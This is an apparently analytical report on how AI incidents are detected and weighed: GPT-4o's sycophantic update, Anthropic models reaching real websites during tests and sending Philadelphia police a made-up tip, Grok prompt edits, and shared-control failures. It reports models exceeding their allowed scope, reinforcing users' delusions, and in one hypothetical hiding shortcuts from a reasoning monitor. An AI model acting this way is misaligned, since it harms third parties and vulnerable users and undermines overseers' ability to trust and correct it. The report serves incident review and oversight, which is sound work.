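*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found the opposite preference. When 1,500 people were given decisions about matters such as investments and donations, they found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable if it had been made more sycophantic than usual. The ordinary chatbot also favoured whichever option the user was leaning towards, but talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, perhaps because they made allowances for the flattery and still learned something. So an A/B test might catch excessive flattery when people want help with a decision. People may be less demanding when they want support in a quarrel, and an average over all of ChatGPT's uses would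 not show this difference.

Microsoft had seen a defect win an A/B test more than a decade earlier. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave some Bing users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. The paper recommends measuring how often people come back, since satisfied users return. This measure can detect a defect that annoys people, but HH also did well on it.

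OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer test might help if people tire of flattery, but not if they come to depend on it. In 2024 OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but if the product were judged by usage, these users would still be counted as its greatest successes.

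A useful test needs questions where a good answer disagrees with the user. Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The AI models they tested cleared the writer 51% of the time on average. A developer could put 200 such posts to the old and new versions of its model. If the old version cleared 100 writers and the new one 130, the difference probably wouldn't be due to chance, and the developer would have found the problem without asking people whether they liked the answers.

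### A workable rule for subjective doubts

OpenAI's decision has a reasonable defence. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and experienced testers can find something odd in almost any new version. If every doubt could stop a release, the most cautious tester would control the schedule. Experts are also often wrong about what users want. Kohavi and colleagues reported that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. Companies run A/B tests partly to avoid relying on their staff's taste.

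This is a good reason to prefer data when a tester and an A/B test disagree about whether users will like something. But OpenAI's testers doubted whether the model was behaving well, which the A/B test did not measure.

A developer can take such doubts seriously without giving every tester a veto:

- A tester's doubt pauses the launch for a fixed time, such as two working days.
- The tester writes down the suspected defect in a form that could be false, such as "it praises bad plans more often than the old version does".
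- Someone else runs a test whose result would be worse if the tester were right.
- The launch goes ahead if the new version does about as well as the old one.
- If nobody can devise a test in time, a named manager may approve a small release and must record why, and staff review conversations from it before anyone expands it.

The developer should also record which doubts turned out to be justified. Testers who rarely object and are usually right when they do deserve more than two days, while an objection provides little information if it comes from a tester who objects to nine updates in ten, good or bad.

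A two-day pause would have slightly delayed some of HH's improvements. OpenAI launched without one and had to start withdrawing the update three days after it finished the rollout. The company has since promised to block launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. Blocking a launch goes further than pausing it, but OpenAI did not say how strong a signal must be or who judges it, and the promise alone does not show that the process changed.

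### How the harm estimate rose

The GPT-4o update is the hardest of these cases to call "low harm". OpenAI said in its first explanation that sycophantic conversations could be uncomfortable, unsettling and distressing. It said in a second, a few days later, that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Neither estimate came from a thorough search for injured users. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. A reviewer in May 2025 could have written "no injury known", but would have needed to add that almost nobody had looked for injuries.

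OpenAI had seen warning signs before the April launch. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Years earlier, OpenAI staff had seen users become attached to Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

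By November 2025 the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. After releasing GPT-5 in August, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the same rate, about 350,000 of April's 500 million weekly users would have shown such signs. This is only a rough estimate of how many vulnerable people might have been exposed to the update, because the rate comes from a later period and a different model. It doesn't measure how many people the update harmed, since many of the 350,000 would have been ill anyway.

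### Separating the update from the model

Most of this evidence concerns GPT-4o from May 2024 to February 2026, but the update was live for only about four days. Neither OpenAI's explanations nor the Times investigation links a particular injury to those days. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died on April 11, two weeks before the update.

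The rollback did not end the problem either. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. According to the Times, it was a late-March version called GG, and Altman wrote after the HH release that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go further back and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The April decision was therefore responsible only for the harm HH did beyond what GG would have done. If someone became delusional while using GG in June, HH was not the cause, though OpenAI had by then received clear warnings about flattery.

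Lawsuits often blur the distinction between the April update (HH) and other versions of GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward" overly supportive answers in a case against the model in general. In the original post, that sentence explains the effect of the April update, so it is good evidence about HH but does not show how any other version behaved.

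Other suits are explicitly about the original design. Fortune (2025) reported on one, filed after a murder-suicide in Connecticut, that blames the May 2024 redesign. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that, before GPT-4o's first release, Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into one week. If this is true, OpenAI's launch decision in 2024 was worse than the one in 2025, and a reviewer should examine the 2024 decision separately.

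The alleged injuries are serious. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025), seven suits filed in November 2025 involve suicides and delusions, and survivors report involuntary commitment and debt. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman who says a stalker used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family and clients. These are the plaintiffs' claims. In the Raine case, OpenAI says the complaint quoted the chats selectively, and it has given the court the transcripts under seal.

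Academic studies also deal mainly with other versions. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and picked disputes in which it had sided with someone most readers thought was in the wrong. This shows that the model was flattering people months before HH.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o after the rollback, using 20-turn conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o flattered the user, reinforced delusions and otherwise behaved badly about three times as often per turn as GPT-5. Its rate of bad behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API, which researchers normally use. One model that was supposed to stay unchanged also reversed its behaviour within two months, so a later test of "GPT-4o" can't show how HH behaved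 in April.

If OpenAI kept both versions, HH and GG, it could measure the update's own effect by running them through the same long conversations and comparing how often each encouraged a delusion or a dangerous plan. It could also search its stored conversations from April 24 to 29 for people in distress and check whether any of them later reported an injury.

Until OpenAI publishes such work, the update should have a provisional harm score of 1, with a note that a higher score is quite possible. GPT-4o as a whole would score 3 if it contributed to even one of the deaths. The update's evidence score is 3. Safety claims about coverage and launch review were false, and the remaining safeguards did not stop the chatbot from congratulating a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing signals through the walls.

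## Measuring how late the failure was noticed

Users complained about the GPT-4o update as soon as it reached them, and OpenAI's staff could see the problem about three days later. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder, and nobody at the company or the police department knew for ten weeks.

A reviewer can measure delays in noticing and stopping a failure with two intervals. The time to detect is the period from the start of the failure until the developer notices it, and the time to stop is the period from then until the failure ends. The reviewer should also record who raised the alarm, because a developer that hears about a failure from a user within an hour may have no working monitor.

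Slow detection can disprove a safety claim even if nothing was damaged. If a release relies on the claim that staff will know within a day when a model starts to misbehave, and they take ten weeks, the claim is false. The delay also creates more opportunities for harm. Suppose an automated test has a model fill in 1,000 web forms a day, and one form in 10,000 could hurt somebody. The average number of dangerous forms is 0.1 if staff notice the problem after a day, and about seven if they notice after 72 days.

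How soon a monitor should notice a fault depends on how common the fault is. Suppose staff read ten of each day's 1,000 runs, chosen at random. They will find a fault that appears in one run in 100 after about ten days on average, but if a fault happens in only a single run, there is a 99% chance that they will never read that run. Finding rare faults requires a program that scans every run.

### Anthropic's searches of its own records

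In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched transcripts from past tests of its Claude models for cases in which a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

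Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. To save time, it had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, staff came across the missed transcripts while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

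An average time to detect calculated for Anthropic on July 30 would have left out the January incident, because nobody knew about it. Every such average leaves out the failures that take longest to find until someone finds them. A developer can get a fairer figure by planting harmless failures in its own tests and recording how many the monitors catch and how soon.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. That is encouraging, but four known cases are a small test, because a monitor that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

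On August 4 an outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported other misbehaviour in a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did at the time, and the model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release.

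On October 9 Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data the owners restricted or charged for, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

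These cases came to light in a review that began in July. A Ukrainian report on the disclosure, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), takes this as a sign that the company knew too little about what its models were doing at the time. That seems fair, because although Anthropic had, to its credit, kept the transcripts, it needed a special search to learn what was in them.

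According to Anthropic, the cases identified so far "had minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those it reported on July 30 and September 9. Outsiders can't check this, because the company withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A reviewer with access to the names should ask each organisation what it can find in its own logs.

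Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The company was in effect conceding that it could not yet rely on its monitoring. The suspension will make some faults harder to find before release, because a model may behave differently on an offline copy of a website than on the real one. It was still the right decision, since the owners of the real websites had never agreed to take part in the tests.

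### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The test that produced the tip used Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers. The model had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department asks the public for information about open homicide cases.

At 11:27 pm on July 18, the model filled in the page's tip form and submitted it. It claimed to remember seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to contact it if this was relevant. The page contained no description of a suspect, and the model left the name and contact fields empty, so the police had no way to reply.

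Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. Anthropic said Claude appeared to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though further analysis might change its view. The distinction matters for understanding the model, but a detective reading the tip could not have known it was an example.

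The police department's system marked Claude's false tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators, so no detective read it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) adds that the tip entered police records, but the email announcing it went to spam.

The spam filter prevented harm, but it also kept the tip from the person most likely to complain. If a detective had spent a day on the tip and become suspicious, the police might have traced it and called Anthropic that month. Failures that bother nobody can go on for a long time, so some of the least harmful incidents have the longest detection times.

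Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, after 72 days. It told the police on October 7, according to the BBC and TechCrunch, or on October 8, according to a note in its own report. The department then found the submission in its records. It saw no sign that its systems had been breached, but called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. It said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

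The complaint covers two delays. If October 7 is correct, the police heard about the tip after 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the failure and another nine to tell the police. The company says it shared the finding as soon as it had finished its technical review. That would be a good reason to wait before publishing but a poor one for not calling the police, because on September 28 Anthropic didn't know that the tip was in a spam folder, and for all it knew someone was investigating it.

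By the end of August, Anthropic had built a classifier that monitors its models in real time. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly getting online. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It probably would not have caught the tip even if it had been running in July, because the model was supposed to be online and filling in a form is not an escape.

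The search of 481 million transcripts apparently missed the tip too, since Anthropic didn't mention it when it published the results on September 9. The search may not have covered that test, or it may have covered it but passed over a polite message on a web form because it targeted something more like a break-in. A reviewer should find out which, because the fix would be wider coverage in the first case and a monitor that detects other kinds of harm in the second.

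The harm score is 0, based on the department's search of its tip records in October 2026. The worst foreseeable harm is that police waste time on a false lead or suspect an innocent person. The evidence score is 2. The claim that staff would promptly notice harmful actions on live websites was false, but the spam filter worked, and detectives would presumably have checked an anonymous tip before acting on it. Neither safeguard was Anthropic's, and a false report sent elsewhere might not have gone through either.

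### Three faults that the tests missed in 2025

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, explains how three separate server faults made Claude's answers worse between early August and mid-September. Users kept reporting that something was wrong, but Anthropic's tests could not confirm it.

The oldest fault, which began on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs than usual. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29 a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of the model's requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

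The other two faults began on August 25 and 26 and affected how the servers chose each word of an answer. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions.

An invented example shows why a test would miss the first fault. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, and a quarter of the answers from the wrong servers change from right to wrong. If 0.8% of the questions go to those servers, the score falls by 0.2 percentage points. Chance alone moves the score by more than a point from one run to the next, so nobody would notice the drop. If questions went to the wrong servers at the rate of the worst hour, the score would fall by four points, which a test on the live servers should detect.

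Anthropic gave similar reasons. Its tests did not capture what users were describing, because the tests were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also produced different symptoms on different kinds of servers, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce.

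Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and fixed or reversed the faults over the following weeks. When negative reports jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect the increase to that day's traffic change. A list of recent changes beside a daily chart of complaints would have made the connection easier to spot.

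The direct harm was mostly bad answers and wasted time. The claim that users were getting the model Anthropic had tested, on servers that ran it correctly, turned out to be false. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live system. This is sensible because a test that finishes before release can't find a fault that begins afterwards.

### Errors during training

Users can't report a fault that occurs before a model is released. For example, a developer might penalise a model in training for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem. A configuration error could then apply the penalty to the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

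The model could then learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts without taking fewer of them. If a monitor counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the notes, the error would make it less reliable while the model's behavior appeared to improve. Finding the error requires a second measure that doesn't depend on the notes, such as checking the finished work for shortcuts.

### Detection times across the cases

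For Bing, Grok and GPT-4o, the table uses the dates the companies and the press published. A dash marks an interval with no figure.

| Case | Time to detect | Time to stop, after that | Who noticed or reported it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, trial in India, 2022 | About 12 weeks, if Microsoft learned of the fault in February 2023 | — | A user |
| Bing preview, 2023 | At most 8 days | About 2 days, by limiting the length of chats | Users and reporters |
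| Grok, February 2025 | — | Prompt, by xAI's account | Users |
| Grok, May 2025 | Less than 2 days | — | Users and journalists |
| Grok, July 2025 | Less than 13 hours | At least 3 hours | Staff, by xAI's account |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 3 days | About 2 days | Users, though testers had doubts before launch |
| Claude's server faults, 2025 | About 3 weeks for the oldest | Up to about 3 weeks | Users |
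| Claude Opus 4.6, unauthorised access, January 2026 | About 7 months | The test was already over | Anthropic staff, collecting records for METR |
| Claude Mythos 5, UK test, 2026 | — | — | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Philadelphia tip, July 2026 | 72 days | The test was already over | Anthropic staff, reviewing old logs |

Most of the short detection times are for chatbots that misbehaved in public, and in most of those cases users noticed first. The short times are evidence that the failures were conspicuous, but not that the companies' monitoring was good. The public did not see the January incident or the Philadelphia tip, and Anthropic took months to find them.

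People outside the developer noticed the failure first in seven of the ten cases. We can't generalize that share to the whole industry, because incidents often become famous precisely because users saw them. A better figure comes from a study by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in cloud services that run generative AI. People reported 38.3% of those incidents and automated monitors reported the rest, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Even this figure covers only detected incidents.

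Sidhu and colleagues add that some harms are too spread out for a developer to detect, so it must rely on reports from the people affected. They also note that more sensitive monitors produce more alerts for staff to sort. Other high-risk industries routinely watch for near misses, but AI has no widely used system for doing so. The Philadelphia tip is the kind of event such a system would collect, and its detection time suggests that many others may be in unread logs.

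### Companies that publish and companies that stay silent

A developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Anthropic's October report was voluntary, and it led to headlines such as *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026). The summary of the Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) included the company's view that the impact was minimal, but many people read only the headline. Executives at other companies could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to search their own records.

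Google took longer to disclose a comparable case. During a security test in May 2026, its Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies. Google says the model stopped each time. The company did not disclose the incident until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Verge. Until then, a count of published incidents would have made Google look better because nobody outside the company knew about this one.

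This is a serious objection to ranking companies by the number of incidents they report, but it doesn't justify ignoring the reports. The absence of published incidents is only weak evidence that a company is safe. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer whose models use the live internet has had an incident of this kind. Suppose also that only one in five developers with such an incident publishes it, because the rest don't look for incidents or don't disclose them. If a developer has published nothing, the reviewer's estimate should fall only to about 55% (0.48 divided by 0.88). The reviewer should therefore record the detection time for a company that has published nothing as unknown, and ask how many transcripts it has searched and what it was looking for.

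A company shouldn't get a lower evidence score for publishing either. The tip took 72 days to find, however candid Anthropic was afterwards, and the police were right to object. Candour should count when the reviewer decides how far to trust the company's account, but only up to a point, because the company chooses which cases to describe and how to rate them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, told TechCrunch that the voluntary disclosure was encouraging but "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". Anthropic found the January break-in only because it was preparing to show its transcripts to an outsider, which supports his point.

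## Deciding how far the finding reaches

People treat most low-harm incidents as evidence of how a company would handle more serious risks. If Anthropic took 72 days to notice a false police tip, it might also be slow to notice something dangerous. When a company fails to stop its chatbot from insulting or flattering users, people doubt that it would stop one from helping somebody make a biological weapon. Whether such conclusions are right depends on why the check failed and whether the company relies on the same check for both risks.

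### The premises and the evidence they need

The argument from a minor risk to a grave one has three premises:

- A check failed for the minor risk.
- The grave risk depends on the same check.
- The check would fail for the grave risk in a similar way.

If they are all true, the developer controls the grave risk less well than it claimed. A disaster may still be unlikely, because the developer may have other checks.

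To establish that a check failed, an investigator needs a record of how the defect got through, such as an edit history or the notes of a launch meeting.

A shared control is a check that guards against several risks. An investigator can look for shared controls by imagining a dangerous change, such as deleting an instruction to refuse questions about nerve agents, and listing every test, approval and piece of software it would go through before reaching users. An organisation chart is a poor substitute for this list, because teams with different names may use the same release software or report to the same manager.

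Whether the check would also fail against a grave risk depends on why it failed. Software that lets an engineer publish a minor edit without approval will almost certainly let through a dangerous one too, because the gap doesn't depend on what the edit contains. A missing test for flattery is only weak evidence of a gap in the developer's weapons testing, which may be excellent. Errors of judgement are harder to assess, since a manager who ignored a vague complaint about tone might listen to a weapons expert. The best evidence is the check's record on grave risks, including any launches it delayed. A developer can also run a drill by submitting a harmless change labelled as dangerous and seeing whether anybody stops it.

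### How broadly to describe the failure

Any failure can look isolated if it is described narrowly enough. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) describes an emergency diesel generator that failed to start in a monthly test because paint had stuck two rods in its fuel system. Workers had painted it just after the previous test. The NRC did not consider the fault limited to that generator, even though the other had not been painted, because staff had failed to verify that equipment still worked after maintenance, and this requirement covered both generators. On a different schedule, workers could have painted both and left neither able to start.

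Similarly, if a page is missing from an emergency manual, the NRC expects the plant to do more than replace it. Staff may need to review how they control procedures and audit a sample of them for other errors. In Grok's case, "a line about South Africa got into the prompt" is as narrow as "a page is missing from the manual." The process that needs repair is the one that let somebody change the live prompt without review. "xAI is careless" would be too broad, because it covers every risk without identifying anything to inspect.

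The NRC does not accept a successful test of the second generator as proof that the problem was confined to the first, because a weak procedure can damage a different part next time. Similarly, if xAI confirmed that none of its other products contained July's three harmful lines, that would not rule out other unwanted text arriving by the same route.

However, the NRC applies this reasoning only to backup components within the same group, such as a plant's generators. It acknowledges that poor maintenance can affect several systems, but current methods and data aren't good enough to calculate that effect, so its estimates may be too low. A chatbot's tone and a weapons risk are less closely related than two generators, so an AI reviewer has to show that they share a weakness instead of presuming it, as the NRC can for generators.

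### How much a weak shared check matters

Suppose a launch review and a separate expert audit are each believed to miss 5% of serious defects. If the two checks are independent, 0.25% of serious defects should get past both, or one in 400. Then a harmless incident reveals that the launch review actually misses half of all defects. The estimate rises to 2.5%, or one in 40, which is ten times as high even though the audit's miss rate hasn't changed.

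A reviewer may doubt that the launch review is as bad at catching grave defects as minor ones. If they think there is a 40% chance that it is, and otherwise keep the original estimate of 0.25%, the expected share of grave defects getting through is 0.4 × 2.5% plus 0.6 × 0.25%, or 1.15%. That is more than four times the original estimate, so the reviewer has a good reason to inspect the control over the grave risk even if the failure probably doesn't carry over.

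These figures are based on the assumption that a defect that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the second. The table shows the results without that assumption.

| Launch review misses | Audit misses | Gets through if the checks are independent | Gets through if they miss the same defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

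With complete overlap, the weaker check catches nothing that the better one misses. The result in the bottom row could occur if the launch reviewers and the auditors both relied on the same faulty test report.

Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes. The NRC uses a formula for two similar components that also works for two checks. If each check misses a defect with probability Q, and a share α of those misses has a cause that affects both checks, the probability that both miss is ((1 − α) × Q)² + α × Q. With Q at 5% and α at only 10%, the probability is 0.2% plus 0.5%, or 0.7%. That is nearly three times the 0.25% for independent checks, and most of it comes from the shared cause.

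Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem if they share a weakness. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail one time in ten, so nine of them add no protection. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives a real example, in which a bomb with four safety mechanisms fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The fall disengaged one mechanism, and the aircraft's break-up made two others useless.

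AI developers create such overlaps when they use one model to check another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that models which write, defend and test software tend to share blind spots. It cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model judging other models favours those similar to itself. Microsoft used GPT-4 to label test conversations from a product that ran on GPT-4, and Anthropic used Claude to review Claude's transcripts. People could check such reviews by reading a random sample of the transcripts the model had passed and counting the problems it missed.

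### Applying the premises to xAI, Microsoft and OpenAI

The finding about xAI's change control applies most widely. In May 2025 somebody added a paragraph about South Africa to Grok's live prompt without review, and in July a code update changed the prompt by accident. A developer may also use the prompt for safety instructions, such as never explaining how to commit a crime. Whoever added the paragraph could presumably have deleted such an instruction just as easily, so any safety instruction in the prompt was only as secure as the change control.

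A deletion might also have gone unnoticed for longer. Users spotted the May edit because Grok brought up South Africa when they asked about baseball. A missing instruction about weapons would change Grok's answers only when somebody asked about weapons, and a person who got the answer they wanted probably wouldn't complain.

The finding does not automatically extend to safeguards outside the prompt. *MechaHitler*, a video by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that test results xAI published in August 2025 showed its Grok 4 model posed serious risks without proper safeguards, including the potential to help someone create a bioweapon. The presenter calls the July incident a blatant demonstration that proper safeguards were not in place. This goes further than the evidence, which shows that xAI had lost control of the instructions for its bot on X. A reviewer would need to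 know where xAI had put its weapons safeguards and whether engineers could change them through the same release process as the bot's instructions.

The same question applies to xAI's work for the US military, which announced a contract with the company a week after the incident. Senator Chuck Schumer objected that the Pentagon would soon be using the model that had called itself MechaHitler. But xAI said the July fault affected only the bot on X. Schumer has more reason to worry if xAI releases changes to the military version through a process similar to the one it used for the bot.

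The Deployment Safety Board was designed as a shared control. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the board's reviews include discovering what a model is capable of. Staff who bypass the board therefore skip its check for dangerous abilities as well as its check of how the model behaves in conversation. Staff might have thought the India trial was safe because Microsoft and OpenAI had already spent time testing GPT-4. They seem to have been right, but people who skip the review because a model seems safe are assuming part of what the review is meant to find out.

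Some evidence suggests that the board's weakness was not limited to one trial. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati testified that Altman once wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board. If she is right, an executive could try to avoid the review by saying it wasn't required, and unless somebody checked, that would work for a dangerous model too. Microsoft's separate review of the finished product could have caught what the board missed, but nothing published shows whether one took place for the trial in India.

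The lack of a flattery test for the GPT-4o update is little evidence of a gap in OpenAI's weapons tests. OpenAI's tests for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, were separate from its behaviour tests and could block a launch, while the behaviour tests could not. OpenAI also admitted that its process for reviewing behaviour was less robust and less formal than the one for the severe risks it tracked.

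The people making the final decisions may not have been so separate. Under OpenAI's plan for severe risks, an advisory group reviews safety reports and sends them to executives and the board. The executives decide, and the board can reverse their decisions, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). The Decoder describes a later safety committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release, but senior management briefs it on the test results, so it is only partly independent of the managers it oversees.

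In April 2025, the people deciding on GPT-4o let good numbers outweigh experts' unease. They could not easily do the same with a failed bioweapons test, because its result is clear and can block a launch. But if a model passed all its weapons tests and an experienced biologist still thought its answers were too useful, the decision would closely resemble the one about GPT-4o. A reviewer should ask OpenAI how it has handled such cases.

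The evidence on that point is mixed. OpenAI says it has always valued red teaming in launch decisions. It has also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as the title of the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* records. This suggests that its managers will sometimes stop a release, though it matters whether they acted on their own tests or under outside pressure. But a lawsuit alleges that Altman cut short the safety testing of the original GPT-4o in 2024. If the plaintiffs prove this, it will be much more direct evidence about severe risks than the flattery was.

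Deciding which tests an update needs may be another shared control. OpenAI tests for severe risks when it thinks a model might be a "frontier" model, one of the most capable. It expected the April update to be fairly subtle, but afterwards concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. Staff who underestimate how much an update changes a model's personality might also underestimate how much it increases the model's dangerous abilities, and so skip the severe-risk tests.

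Findings about shared controls also have to reach the people who assess severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for those assessments. A harmless event may not count as serious, so somebody should report it to the assessors whenever it reveals a weakness in a check they rely on.

### How small deviations become normal

Rosie Campbell objected to the test in India because of the habits it might set before models became more dangerous. She also agreed, when OpenAI's lawyer questioned her, that the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's, TechCrunch reported.

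David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, took a similar position on GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice. He was a paid expert for Musk's side and assumed its facts were true, but his reasoning doesn't depend on who paid him. If a board accepts a skipped review because nothing went wrong, whether it enforces the rule depends on luck.

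The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how such habits can develop in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, calculated that the rings could lose more material and still seal, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they did the same, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement.

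On the night before the last launch, the rocket contractor's engineers advised waiting because of the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the contractor's managers withdrew the advice. Vaughan called the long process behind this decision the "normalization of deviance". She found that people had mostly followed the rules, and that through their formal reviews they had gradually come to treat a warning sign as an expected condition.

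The same thing can happen to a launch rule. Imagine a developer that requires its weapons test report five days before each release. One report arrives four days before, and a manager approves the exception. The next arrives two days before, which seems only slightly worse. A year later, the report arrives after the release. Each exception looked small beside the previous one, so a reviewer should compare each one with the original rule.

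Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents partly fit this pattern. In the worst of them, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic says it had described milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Staff had therefore noticed and recorded the warning sign. To call this normalisation, a reviewer would also need evidence that staff had come to regard the behaviour as acceptable, perhaps from records of how they decided to respond.

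The analogy with Challenger has several weaknesses. The damage to the rings was an early form of the failure that destroyed the shuttle, but flattery is not an early form of help with a bioweapon. Only the habit of accepting deviations could carry over from one risk to the other, and only if the same people or rules govern both. The engineers Vaughan studied also took their evidence through formal reviews over several years, whereas somebody apparently bypassed the review in India and in the Grok incident of May. One or two such events do not establish a habit. The GPT-4o launch is closer to Vaughan's account because people considered a warning and accepted the risk, but it was a single decision.

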